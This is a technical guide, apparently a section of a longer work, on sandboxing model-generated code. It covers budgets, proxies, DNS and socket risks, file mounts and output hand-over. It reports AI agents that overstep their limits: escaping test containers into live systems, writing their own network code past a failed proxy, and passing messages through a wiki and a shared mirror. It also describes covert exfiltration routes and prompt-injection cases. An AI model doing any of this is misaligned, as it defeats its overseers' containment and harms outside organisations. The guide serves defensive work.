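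The supervisor also has to apply the spending limit before each call. It can calculate the highest possible price from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the answer, reserve that amount, and return the unused part afterwards. If it deducted the price only after each answer, 16 simultaneous calls could all pass the check when the budget covered only one.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's results show why average cost is a poor guide to the right budget. On the OOLONG test, a depth-2 system cost an average of $1.10 per task, with a standard deviation of $3.25. Across their tests, the median run cost less than giving the whole prompt to the model directly, but a few runs in which the system had difficulty finding an answer raised the average above the cost of the direct call. They left the risk of "exploding sub-call costs" to future work.

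Some libraries now include such limits. *feat*, a change to RLM's code by rawwerks and alexzhang13, added a budget in dollars and passed whatever remained of it to each child run. The published defaults in RLM's interface allow one level of calls and 30 turns, but set no limit on money, tokens or time. DSPy's *RLM* caps the calls in a run and counts every prompt in a batch separately. If a program exceeds the cap, the model receives the error and can finish the work in ordinary Python. The count restarts with each run, so an application that starts ten runs for one user gives that user ten times the cap. An operator with many users also needs a daily limit for each of them.

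### When both processes wait

A supervisor often starts a script, waits for it to exit and then reads its output. With a call-back channel, this can cause a deadlock, because the script waits for a reply to its first request while the supervisor waits for the script to exit. A test script that makes no calls finishes normally, so developers may not notice the fault until somebody uses the channel.

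The supervisor has to answer requests while the program runs. RLM uses a background thread on the host to collect and answer them. Anthropic's API ends its response to the application whenever the code pauses for a tool call, and the application sends the tool's result in a new request with the waiting container's identifier.

Recursion can bring the deadlock back. Suppose the supervisor allows four runs at a time, and four scripts each start a child run and wait for it. The parents hold all four places, so no child can start and no parent can finish. To prevent this, the supervisor can free a parent's place while the parent waits, or reserve separate places for each level of recursion.

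A limit on elapsed time also includes the time code spends waiting for model calls. If the analyst's script makes 40 model calls of three seconds each and computes for two seconds, it needs 122 seconds. A 60-second limit would stop it about halfway, after roughly one second of computing. A five-minute limit would let the script finish, but it would also let an endless loop occupy a processor for five minutes. Synalinks, another implementation of recursive language models, limits the elapsed time of each piece of code, so slow model calls presumably count towards that limit.

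Three separate limits work better: one on processor time, a timeout for each call, and a longer deadline for the whole run. The kernel can count processor time, which increases only while the program computes. The run needs a deadline because a waiting script still takes up memory. If the clock just stopped during calls, a script with two threads could compute in one without being timed while the other waits.

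An operator can also shorten the wait by running model calls in parallel. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab made their calls one after another and found this slow. At two seconds per call, 500 calls take almost 17 minutes in sequence but just over one minute when run 16 at a time. The open-source program deepseek-tui allows up to 16 prompts in a batch and gives each call 120 seconds.

When a call times out, the operation may still be in progress. Anthropic's container waits 270 seconds for a tool's result before the code receives a timeout error, and Claude then typically tries again. Repeating a database query only wastes time, but a second payment request could charge somebody twice. That request will normally have a new identifier, so the application needs another way to recognise the repeat, such as an invoice number.

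### What the measurements compare

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested two versions of their system, one in which the code could call a model and one in which it could not. Both kept the prompt in a variable and let the model write code, so the difference between their results is the best available measure of what model calls add. When GPT-5 was the main model, the code called the smaller GPT-5-mini.

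| Test and prompt length in tokens | GPT-5, no calls | GPT-5, depth 1 | Qwen3-Coder, no calls | Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

CodeQA consists of questions about software repositories, and answering a BrowseComp-Plus question takes facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. In OOLONG, the system must label almost every line and combine the labels, much as the analyst's script must do with comments. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must consider almost every pair of entries. Model calls helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where code that couldn't call a model had to rely on keywords, but they lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus.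 OOLONG had only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so differences of a few points on those tests mean little.

The improvement also raised the average cost per task. GPT-5 scored 44.0 on OOLONG for $0.14 when it read the whole prompt directly, and the depth-1 system scored 56.0 for $0.43. More depth had mixed effects. At depth 3, GPT-5 rose to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, while Qwen3-Coder fell to 32.0 on OOLONG. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the weaker results to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which recursion carries into the child runs.

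Cloudflare's best-known figure is a 99.9% reduction in the tokens taken up by tool descriptions in the prompt. Its later Code Mode server covers more than 2,500 API operations with two tools, whose descriptions take up roughly 1,000 tokens, according to Tomé and Curry in *Code Mode*. Providing one tool per operation would take about 1.17 million tokens, according to sysdesign-wiki's summary of Cloudflare's post. The 99.9% figure does not measure how many tokens a whole task uses or how often the model completes it correctly. Varda and Pai also report that models handle more tools, and more complex ones, when they can write code, but they give no measurements.

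Anthropic tested the same tools with and without letting code call them. On a project-management test with 75 tools, calling them from code cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On two web-research tests, letting code call basic search tools improved performance by an average of 11% and cut input tokens by 24%. Outsiders cannot easily check the project-management result because it comes from an internal evaluation of a model Anthropic does not name.

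Anthropic also reports that the method did not help on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. Each turn needs only one or two tool calls in sequence. Scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%, because a script saves nothing when the model has to read each result before choosing the next step. The script for the analyst's first question, about missed targets, makes no model or tool calls, so the supervisor can run it without opening the channel.

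## Should the executor reach the network, and through whom?

A script that only adds up orders by region works without a network connection. Other scripts need exchange rates, a model's answers or a package from a public registry, and any connection that brings these in can also be used to send the order data out. The operator can choose among four levels of access.

| Access | Tasks that need it | Data that could leave |
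|---|---|---|
| No network | Adding up orders; running tests once the packages are in place | Only what the script prints or saves, if another program sends it on |
| One local channel to the supervisor | Fetching exchange rates; asking a model about comments | Whatever fits into the inputs of the permitted operations |
| A proxy with an allowlist | Installing packages; cloning a code repository | Anything the executor can read, sent to a permitted destination |
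| Open access | Research on websites that nobody could list beforehand | Anything the executor can read, sent anywhere |

The agent software Moltis gives its containers no network by default. Moltis' *Trusted Network Mode* calls this the safest option but notes that it breaks any task that installs packages, fetches data or calls an API. Blocking the network also doesn't protect any orders the script prints, since those still go to the model provider.

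A single local channel suits the exchange-rate script. Hostile code could still hide a little data in its requests. Suppose the service knows 150 currencies and the broker accepts 20 requests per run, each with up to 30 currency codes in any order. Each code can carry about 7.2 bits, so the codes in one run could carry about 540 bytes, enough for perhaps ten customers' addresses. If the broker removes duplicates and sorts the codes before sending them, the limit falls to about 260 bytes. Only the exchange-rate service would receive the hidden data. The same script could send all 10,000 orders in a few seconds through a proxy that forwards free text.

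Open network access is hard to justify for generated code, because a search or page-fetching tool outside the executor can often do the same job. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI limited its high-risk research workloads to a cached internet service, available only where a workflow needs it. If the service already has a copy of a page, the code's request doesn't have to leave OpenAI's network.

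An agent with open network access can also affect strangers. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, while performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. A proxy that let the model read pages but not submit forms would probably have prevented this.

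Training a model to refuse harmful requests cannot replace network limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but led it to send out cloud credentials. Claude sent them out in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the request came from the user, Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and on which files Claude could read would have stopped this.

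### An executor with no network interface

A network interface is the real or virtual device through which a machine or container exchanges traffic with others. In the closed design, the executor's only interface is loopback, which leads back to itself, and it reaches an outside proxy through a socket. A container can use a Unix socket, which connects two processes on the same machine and appears as a file that the supervisor makes visible inside the container. A microVM can use a virtual-machine socket, or vsock, which similarly connects it to its host.

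```
[ script --> relay --> socket ]  <-->  [ proxy --> network ]
          executor                       supervisor's side
```

A request for exchange rates then travels as follows.

1. The script's HTTP library sends the request to a port on the loopback interface. A small relay program copies it into the socket.
2. The proxy identifies the run by the socket and compares the requested host name with that run's allowlist. It refuses and logs any name that isn't on the list.
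3. The proxy looks up the host's address and checks that the address is public.
4. It connects to the address it has just checked, adds the credential if the service needs one, and forwards the request.
5. It logs the destination, the size and the outcome, and returns the reply through the socket.

Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses `socat` as its relay. Anthropic also offers an optional filter that blocks other Unix sockets, since a local socket can lead to a far more powerful service than the proxy, such as the program that manages the host's containers. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that an agent with access to that program's socket would have full access to the user's environment, so Docker runs a separate copy of the program inside each sandbox.

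When the executor and the proxy run on different machines in a cloud, the executor needs a network interface to reach the proxy. Anthropic advises operators to put the executor in a private subnet with no internet gateway, and to set firewall rules that block all outgoing traffic except to the proxy. The boundary then depends on these rules, so code in the executor must not have permission to change them.

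### Why a proxy setting is not enforcement

Developers often direct traffic to a proxy with the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`. These variables give a program the proxy's address but don't force the program to use it. Anthropic's deployment guide notes that `curl`, `pip`, `npm` and `git` use the variables, while the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. A hostile script can also ignore them and open its own connection.

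The proxy variables help programs find the proxy, but something else has to block direct connections from programs that ignore them. In the closed design, those connections fail because the executor has no network interface. If the executor does have one, the operator can put the executor on an internal network with no outside route and connect only the proxy to both that network and the outside. The executor can still reach everything else on the internal network, so that network should contain only the executor and the proxy. A transparent proxy helps with programs that ignore the variables, because the network redirects their connections to it.

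The executor's route to the network must also stay closed when the proxy fails. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that an internal OpenAI model tried to reach the internet with its own network code after its sandbox's proxy failed.

### What a proxy can check

| What the proxy reads | What it can decide | What it cannot tell |
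|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Whether the address is public and on the list | Which of several websites at that address the script wants |
| Host name | Whether the stated host is on the list | Whether the encrypted request is for that host, and what it contains |
| Decrypted request | Whether the method, path and account are permitted | Whether permitted text hides stolen data |

Checking addresses alone is often too coarse, because many websites can share one address. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to call OpenAI's API might reach an attacker's endpoint through the same address.

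A host-name check avoids some of this. When a program opens an encrypted connection through a proxy, it sends the destination's host name in plain text, and the proxy compares that name with its list. But the program supplies the name and can put a different one in the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. Whether the request reaches the other host depends on how the hosting provider handles the mismatch. Anthropic and Docker both list domain fronting as a limit of their host-name filters.

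A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the two names. It can also read the method, which shows whether a request fetches or submits something, and the path, which identifies the resource on the host. For the analyst's script, the rule could permit only `GET` requests to `/latest` on `rates.example`. Sandlock supports such rules, but the developer has to turn on inspection for encrypted traffic. The rule should also cover the request's parameters, since they can carry data.

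Decryption takes some processor time and also adds work and risk. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificates reject the proxy's certificate until someone changes them to accept it. The proxy has to verify the real service's certificate, since the executor no longer sees it. The proxy also handles every password and document in plain text, so a flaw in it or careless logging can expose more than it could without decryption. Decryption is worth these drawbacks for a service that needs a credential or lets anyone upload. For a documentation site that accepts no uploads, a host-name check may be enough.

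### Name lookups and private addresses

An executor that can make arbitrary Domain Name System (DNS) lookups can send data out, though slowly, even if a firewall blocks the connections that would normally follow. To connect to a host by name, a program first looks up the host's address, and a resolver can pass that query on to a name server controlled by the domain's owner. Hostile code can therefore send data to that server by putting it in the name it looks up.

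In the closed design, only the proxy makes DNS lookups, and it checks the allowlist first. Docker instead sends lookups from its sandboxes through an internal resolver that enforces the network policy. Docker also blocks ICMP, the protocol behind `ping`, which can carry data too.

Sandlock can't permit wildcards such as `*.example.com`, because it looks up hosts at the start of a run and its supervisor needs a definite address for each one. Wildcards also weaken a host-name check, since some hosting services let any customer choose a name under their domain. Because the lookups happen early, a script could lose access if a service changes its address during a long run.

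The owner of a permitted domain chooses the address that a lookup returns, and could choose one on the operator's private network, which the proxy can reach although the executor cannot. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a third-party guide to OpenAI's coding agent, describes a second check against this. After the lookup, the proxy refuses private addresses and link-local addresses (which work only within one local network segment), even for a permitted name, unless the developer has turned the check off.

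Cloud providers commonly offer a metadata service at a link-local address, where programs on a virtual machine can get details of the machine and often temporary credentials for the cloud account it runs under. An executor that reaches the service could obtain a credential it was not meant to have, and if the proxy forwards the request, the credential may be the proxy's own. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* includes metadata addresses among the boundaries an operator should test. The operator should block the service at both the executor and the proxy. Anthropic also recommends minimal permissions for the agent's cloud account, which would limit the damage if both blocks failed.

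### When a permitted destination receives the data

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine whose network allowlist has to include Anthropic's API. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a user's file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using a key the attacker supplied. The proxy let the upload through because it checked the request's destination but not whose account the request used.

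Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that decrypts requests to its API and passes only those that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the API fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. An operator whose proxy runs outside the executor can make the same check there, where code that takes over the executor cannot switch it off.

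Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that covers every function the destination offers. It had previously thought of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. The risk is greatest with services where anyone can open an account, such as file storage, code hosting and model APIs. For example, Docker notes that a `github.com` entry meant for one repository also permits access to everyone else's. Even a harmless site can serve as a channel. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents storing messages on a public wiki, which OpenAI has acknowledged.

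The broker should replace any credential the executor supplies with its own, so that uploads go to the operator's account. It could instead reject the request, as Anthropic's proxy does, which would also alert the supervisor that something is wrong. Replacing only the authorisation header may not be enough, because some services also accept keys in the URL or request body.

Replacing credentials does not stop a script from leaking data if the service accepts anonymous posts or the operator's account can post publicly. For example, the script could put customers' names in a public comment under the company's account. For such services, the proxy needs to restrict HTTP methods and paths, or the broker should offer one narrow operation instead of access to the whole site.

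Asking the user to approve each new destination is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic says the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox handles these confirmations, but in its usage data, people approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A host name also reveals little about what the code will send there. An operator who runs scripts for many analysts can decide on the list of allowed destinations once, before any analyst starts a task.

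### Installing packages and removing access

Suppose the analyst's script needs the charting library seaborn and the executor doesn't have it. Installing a package requires network access and may run code from the package. The operator can avoid both during the run by building common packages into the executor's image. To install other packages, the executor needs access to a public registry or a mirror, which is a server on the operator's network with copies of public packages.

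A public package registry accepts uploads as well as downloads. During one of Anthropic's security tests in 2026, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, Python's public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. A proxy that permits only downloads would have blocked the upload.

A mirror lets executors avoid contacting the public registry, but they all share it. OpenAI's research containers used internal mirrors, one of which ran software called Artifactory. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for that mirror, and they used the credential's write access to leave messages for one another. Agents later reached the internet through flaws in the software. OpenAI first removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. A mirror should accept only download requests from executors, and a separate firewall should limit the mirror's own connections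 to the registries it copies.

Most scripts need a registry only at the start, so the supervisor can withdraw access before they see private data.

1. It starts an executor that can reach the registry but holds neither the spreadsheet nor any key.
2. It installs the packages there and stops the executor.
3. It starts a new executor with the installed packages, which it makes read-only, and the spreadsheet. This one has no route to the registry.

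Vercel likewise argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that the operator should control how network permissions change during a workload's life. Using one executor throughout would be quicker, but a connection opened during package installation might survive a change to the allowlist, and a process the package left running could use it. The supervisor would have to close every open connection when it changes the rules.

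With separate executors, a malicious package can still read the spreadsheet and falsify the chart, but it cannot send the orders to its author over the network. If the agent needs another package later, the supervisor can install it in another executor that holds no data and add the installed package to the next run.

### Test agents that reached live systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that provided an indirect path. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access, and requires them to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the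 surrounding cluster.

Another agent reached the internet from an OpenAI training sandbox in September. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding left an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, with live internet access, although the prompt told Claude it had none. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude got into real systems belonging to three organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search raised the number of incidents to four, including one from January that Anthropic did not find until August.

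Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default. Only the model's API should be reachable, the keys should stay outside the environment, and somebody should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta also traced incidents to misconfigured test environments, and that a Meta spokesperson attributed Meta's case to an error by Irregular.

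Evidence about a case in October is weaker because it comes from a second-hand account in Russian, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs, a research company, reportedly gave agents an impossible task involving the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. After the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server's address and connected to it again. If the account is right, the researchers had switched the agents to the copy but left the real site reachable.

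An operator can test for open routes from inside the executor before the spreadsheet arrives. A failed request alone doesn't show that a route is blocked, because a crashed proxy or a misspelt host name would also make it fail. Aident AI recommends checking that forbidden routes fail and that approved ones work. For the analyst's script, the test would try to reach an unlisted host by name and by address, look up a name, and contact the metadata service and a private address. It would then fetch one exchange rate through the proxy. The supervisor should start the script only if the exchange rate arrives and all the other attempts fail.

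## Which files should the executor see, and which may it change?

Blocking the network stops the analyst's script from sending the orders out itself. The script can still print a key from a readable file, and the agent loop will pass that output to the model provider. It can also write a file that an unrestricted program on the host later opens and acts on. The operator therefore has to decide which files enter the executor, which of them the script can change, and how finished files get out.

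### A default layout

A mount is a directory from the host or a storage service that appears inside the executor as read-only or writable. The workspace is the directory where the script may create and change files for its task. The following layout suits the analyst's script and most similar tasks.

| Path in the executor | Access | What the analyst's run keeps there |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc` | Read-only | Python, its packages and system settings |
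| `/inputs` | Read-only | A copy of the spreadsheet |
| `/tmp` | Writable, at most 100 MB | Scratch files that nobody needs after the run |
| `/workspace` | Writable, with a size limit | The script and its intermediate files |
| `/output` | Writable, with a size limit | The table or chart for the analyst |

NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* explains why system files should stay read-only. An agent that can write to `/usr` or `/lib` can replace programs such as `curl` with altered versions, and one that can write to `/etc` can change name lookups, trusted certificates and user accounts. Discarding the executor after each run limits this damage to one run. But the supervisor may run its own commands in the executor during that run, and those commands should use the original programs.

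If the inputs are read-only, a bug cannot overwrite the orders, and a second attempt starts from the same data. The supervisor should copy the spreadsheet in instead of mounting its folder, which probably holds other people's files.

The temporary directory needs a size limit because a script that fills the host's disk can stop every other run on the machine. In its example of a hardened container, Anthropic allows 100 MB for `/tmp` and 500 MB for the home directory. Both exist only in memory and disappear when the container stops. Their contents normally count towards the container's memory limit, which is 2 GB in that example, so a script that fills both has about 1.4 GB left for its data. The kernel also blocks program files stored in either directory from starting. Python can still read and run a script from there, but a package with compiled parts may fail if installed there.

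On a developer's computer, sandboxed commands often share `/tmp` with unrestricted programs. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* describes a Linux option, off by default, that gives each workspace a private `/tmp`. Cursor uses the private folder only if it is a real folder that the user owns and nobody else can write to.

The output directory is separate from the workspace so that the supervisor can collect results from one place and delete everything else without looking at it.

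### Secrets in read-only files

A script can't change the files in a read-only mount, but it can still read and print any of them. Anthropic lists files to leave out or clean before mounting a code directory.

| File | What it may hold |
|---|---|
| `.env`, `.env.local` | API keys and database passwords |
| `~/.git-credentials` | Git passwords and tokens in plain text |
| `~/.aws/credentials`, `~/.azure/`, Google Cloud's default credentials file | Keys to cloud accounts |
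| `~/.docker/config.json`, `~/.kube/config` | Access to container registries and clusters |
| `.npmrc`, `.pypirc` | Tokens for package registries |
| `*.pem`, `*.key` | Private keys |

Coding agents that run on a developer's machine tend to restrict reading much less than writing. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the whole computer by default, except for certain denied directories. The code editor Zed also lets its agent's sandboxed commands read most of the file system. Cursor's default setting lets commands read `~/.ssh`, where people usually keep their private login keys, while a stricter setting exposes only the list of known hosts. One of Cursor's sample configurations also makes `~/.docker` readable and writable, although that directory is on Anthropic's list.

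An operator can block secret files with a filename pattern, but the pattern may miss some. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to deny Codex access to every file whose name ends in `.env`. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user can limit how many directory levels it searches. With a limit of three, a matching file below the third level may stay readable.

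Copying only the necessary files into the executor is safer because a forgotten secret stays outside. For a software task, the copy should leave out the repository's history unless the task needs it, since Git keeps old versions of files and a deleted key may still be in one of them. Even the analyst's spreadsheet may contain hidden sheets or a saved database password. The supervisor could give the script only the sheet that the question concerns, exported as plain text.

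### Files that trusted programs later obey

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws that the security company Pillar found in the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself.

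Cursor's Python extension found and ran the project's interpreter, which the sandboxed agent could change. Cursor also ran commands from a settings file in the workspace without a sandbox. Antigravity's agent could write a task file that the editor later ran automatically. The agents were allowed to write all of these files, and nothing stopped programs with the user's full rights from using them.

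Pillar sells a product that monitors such hand-offs, so it has an interest in making them look common. The individual findings are still well supported. Cohen and colleagues list three flaws of this kind in Cursor as fixed, two of them with published advisories. Google accepted the Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them because it judged the flaws hard to exploit.

The supervisor must never load code or settings from a path that the executor can write to. This also applies to any file those settings refer to. A settings file in a protected directory may name a script in the workspace, and protecting the settings achieves little if the executor can rewrite the script. The supervisor should also start in its own directory, because Python may search the current directory for modules to import.

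Sharing dependencies can break the rule less visibly. Cursor has an option, off by default, that lets sandboxed and unrestricted commands share the caches of package managers such as npm and pip. When this option is on, hostile code in the sandbox might alter a cached package that an unrestricted command later installs. Separate caches avoid this but take more disk space and download time.

Exceptions to the sandbox create a similar problem. Claude Code users can list commands to run outside it, because some tools don't work inside. Anthropic warns against listing an interpreter, or a tool such as `docker compose` that acts on a file in the working directory. Claude could write that file inside the sandbox, then run the listed command on it with the user's full access.

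Some tasks produce code that will eventually run elsewhere. If the model has repaired a program, somebody has to build and test it, and the repair may have changed the build script. The supervisor can run the build and the tests in an executor too. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend running such helpers under the agent's own restrictions where possible. The supervisor can then export the changed source files as a patch and apply it to a clean copy of the repository, whose hooks and local settings the executor has never been able to change. A person still has to review the patch before anyone runs the program with more rights.

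### What coding agents write-protect

A developer who wants an agent to edit a project in place cannot easily block its access to the whole directory, so coding agents protect particular paths inside it. Git is a common concern because a repository can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs when somebody commits or pushes changes.

| Agent | Protected paths | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Git's hooks, configuration and attributes; `.vscode`; JSON settings in `.cursor` and `.claude` | Rules, commands, skills and agent definitions in `.cursor` |
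| OpenAI's Codex | All of `.git`; `.agents` and `.codex` where those directories exist | Other settings, unless the user's profile protects them |
| Zed | All Git metadata | Other files in the project |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | A prompt before writes to `.git`, `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.idea` and `.husky` | Everything, in the mode that skips prompts |
| Docker's sandboxes | None in the mounted directory | Everything, including hooks and build scripts |

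In some repositories, `.git` is a small file that points to the real Git directory elsewhere. A simple path rule would miss that directory, but Codex protects it too, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. One of the flaws Pillar found in Cursor, since fixed, came from a path rule that did not account for this kind of indirection.

Protecting all Git metadata also prevents the agent from committing its work inside the sandbox, because a commit writes to the Git directory. Zed does not allow exceptions while a command is in the sandbox, even if the user has approved writing everywhere else. Cursor's narrower list should still allow ordinary commits, but it has to include every part of the Git directory that can cause a program to run.

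The directories that Cursor leaves open seem, from their names, to hold instructions for the agent. Text files like these can influence a later session even though no program executes them, so an operator who reuses a workspace should treat them as text that a stranger may have written.

Claude Code's permission prompts are separate from its operating-system sandbox. Anthropic notes that Claude's file-editing tools run outside the sandbox and follow permission rules instead. A downloaded repository cannot use its project settings to turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. The user can turn them off, but Anthropic advises doing so only for trusted work, because a command could then change shell start-up files or Claude Code's own settings and gain more access on the next run.

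Docker relies on users to review changed files. Its *Workspace trust* tells them to treat these files like a pull request (a proposed change to a repository) from an untrusted contributor. The usual review command, `git diff`, does not show Git hooks, so users have to inspect them separately. Docker's separate-branch option doesn't help here because the agent can still write to the whole repository.

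These lists of protected paths can miss something, as any list of known dangers can. They are a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants to see edits immediately. The analyst's service doesn't need this, so its supervisor can take one file of a known type from the output directory and ignore the rest.

### Control sockets

Some mounted files let a process communicate with a running program. The best-known is `docker.sock`, which connects to Docker's daemon, the program that manages the host's containers. The daemon usually runs as root, and Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* warns that a process that can reach this socket effectively has full control of the host.

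Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this. A read-only mount stops a process from deleting or renaming the socket, but the process can still connect to it and send requests. Anthropic's hardened container relies on this behaviour, since the agent sends all its outgoing requests through a network proxy socket that is mounted read-only. The daemon or proxy that receives a request determines how to handle it and acts with its own rights, so the socket file's permissions are a poor guide to what a caller can achieve.

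Cohen and colleagues report this gap in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, whose agents could reach Docker's daemon from otherwise restrictive sandboxes. They list the issue as fixed. Other local services, such as build daemons, databases and cloud command-line tools, can create the same kind of gap.

The simplest fix is to keep the Docker socket out of the executor. If a script must start containers, it can have a separate daemon inside its own virtual machine, as in Docker's sandboxes. A program that only needs to list containers can use a filtering proxy such as *Docker Socket Protector*, which provides its own socket and exposes only selected operations. The filter then becomes part of the trusted code, and allowing one operation it should have blocked can defeat the protection. OpenAI's network proxy for Codex allows only the Unix sockets that the user lists individually, so at least each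 one is a deliberate choice.

### Four ways to let a script change files

If the analyst asks for corrections to a whole folder of spreadsheets, the script has to change existing files. The operator can allow this in four ways.

| Method | When the real files change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writes | At once | A mistake takes effect before anyone sees it |
| Copied workspace | When the supervisor copies chosen files back | Copying takes time and disk space |
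| Overlay | When someone applies the changes | The host must support the overlay |
| Copy-on-write with commit or discard | At the commit | The sandbox has to intercept or redirect writes |

Copying is simple and works well for small inputs, but copying an 8 GB folder at 500 MB per second delays the script by 16 seconds. An overlay avoids most of that work. The script can read the original folder, but its changes go into a separate layer, which Anthropic says the user can inspect, apply or discard. This approach is generally called copy-on-write. The script shares the original until it changes something, so only the changed data takes up extra space. The fourth method makes the final decision to apply or discard changes part of the sandbox.

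Wang and Zheng's Sandlock offers these choices for the changes it has captured.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| `COMMIT` | Sandlock merges the changes into the real directory |
| `ABORT` | Sandlock discards them |
| `KEEP` | Sandlock leaves them in place for inspection |
| Dry run | The user can preview what the command would change |

Suppose the script corrects `targets.csv` and deletes `old.csv`. In Sandlock's default method, the kernel notifies the supervisor when the script opens, deletes, renames or lists files. The supervisor redirects the correction to an upper directory, and the original folder serves as the lower one. If the script reopens `targets.csv`, it gets the corrected version, while files it hasn't changed still come from the original folder. When the script lists the directory, the supervisor merges the two layers and leaves out `old.csv`. Both original files remain unchanged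 on the host.

This method needs no special view of the file system, but it adds an exchange with the supervisor each time the script opens a file, which may slow the import of large packages. Sandlock can instead use BranchFS, a separate file system that captures the writes itself. Sandlock creates a branch at the start and commits or discards it at the end, and the operator can limit the branch's size. If the script exceeds the limit, it gets the usual disk-full error.

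Wang and Zheng give no timings for either method, and none of their ten effectiveness checks covers a commit or a discard. An operator should therefore test both, including what happens if the supervisor fails halfway through a merge.

For model-generated code, `KEEP` is usually the better setting. If the operator selects `COMMIT` in advance, a hostile hook or build script reaches the real directory without anyone looking at it. With `KEEP`, the supervisor can check the changes first and commit only the expected files. It also has to check whether the analyst has edited the same spreadsheet in the meantime, because a merge might overwrite the newer version.

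### What discarding changes cannot undo

Discarding the upper directory restores the files but does not undo the script's other effects. Sandlock does not capture network effects, so it cannot recall a message the script has sent, reverse a payment, restore a deleted database record or recover money spent on model calls. If the script has printed a password, the model provider has already received it.

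Running the script again after a discard can also repeat these effects, for example by posting the regional totals twice. Wang and Zheng also point to ACRFence, later work on attacks against rollback.

One proposal is to hold outgoing web requests in the proxy until the host commits the run. This would work for a notification but not for an exchange-rate lookup, because the script needs the answer before it can finish. For the analyst's report, the script can write the totals to a file and make no outside changes. The broker sends the report after the supervisor has accepted the file.

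### Handing over one output file

Suppose the finished file is `regions.csv` and the analyst must approve it before it goes to the reporting service. The executor chose the file's name, type and contents, and the supervisor can probably read files the executor cannot. A safe hand-over takes seven steps.

1. The supervisor stops every process in the executor, including any that the script left running in the background, and waits until they have ended.
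2. It opens `regions.csv` from within the output directory and tells the kernel to refuse links and any path that leads outside. Linux's `openat2` call has options for both. The older `O_NOFOLLOW` option checks only the last part of a path. The supervisor also asks the kernel not to wait, since opening a named pipe (a channel between processes that looks like a file) could otherwise block it indefinitely.
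3. It asks the kernel for the type and size of the file it has just opened, without looking up the name again. It accepts only an ordinary file below the size limit. It also refuses a file that has a second name elsewhere on the disk, which Linux calls a hard link. Putting the output directory on its own file system rules out hard links to files elsewhere.
4. It copies the data from the open file into a directory that the executor has never been able to write, and stops if the copy exceeds the limit.
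5. It checks the contents of the copy and calculates a digest, a short value computed from all the bytes. With a standard function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest.
6. It shows the copy to the analyst and records the approval together with the digest and the destination.
7. The broker reads the copy into memory, calculates the digest again and compares it with the approved one. If they match, it sends the bytes it has in memory.

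The approval might look like this:

```
file:         regions.csv, 1,184 bytes
SHA-256:      4b1e...c07a
destination:  reporting service, regional sales report
approved by:  the analyst, for this run only
```

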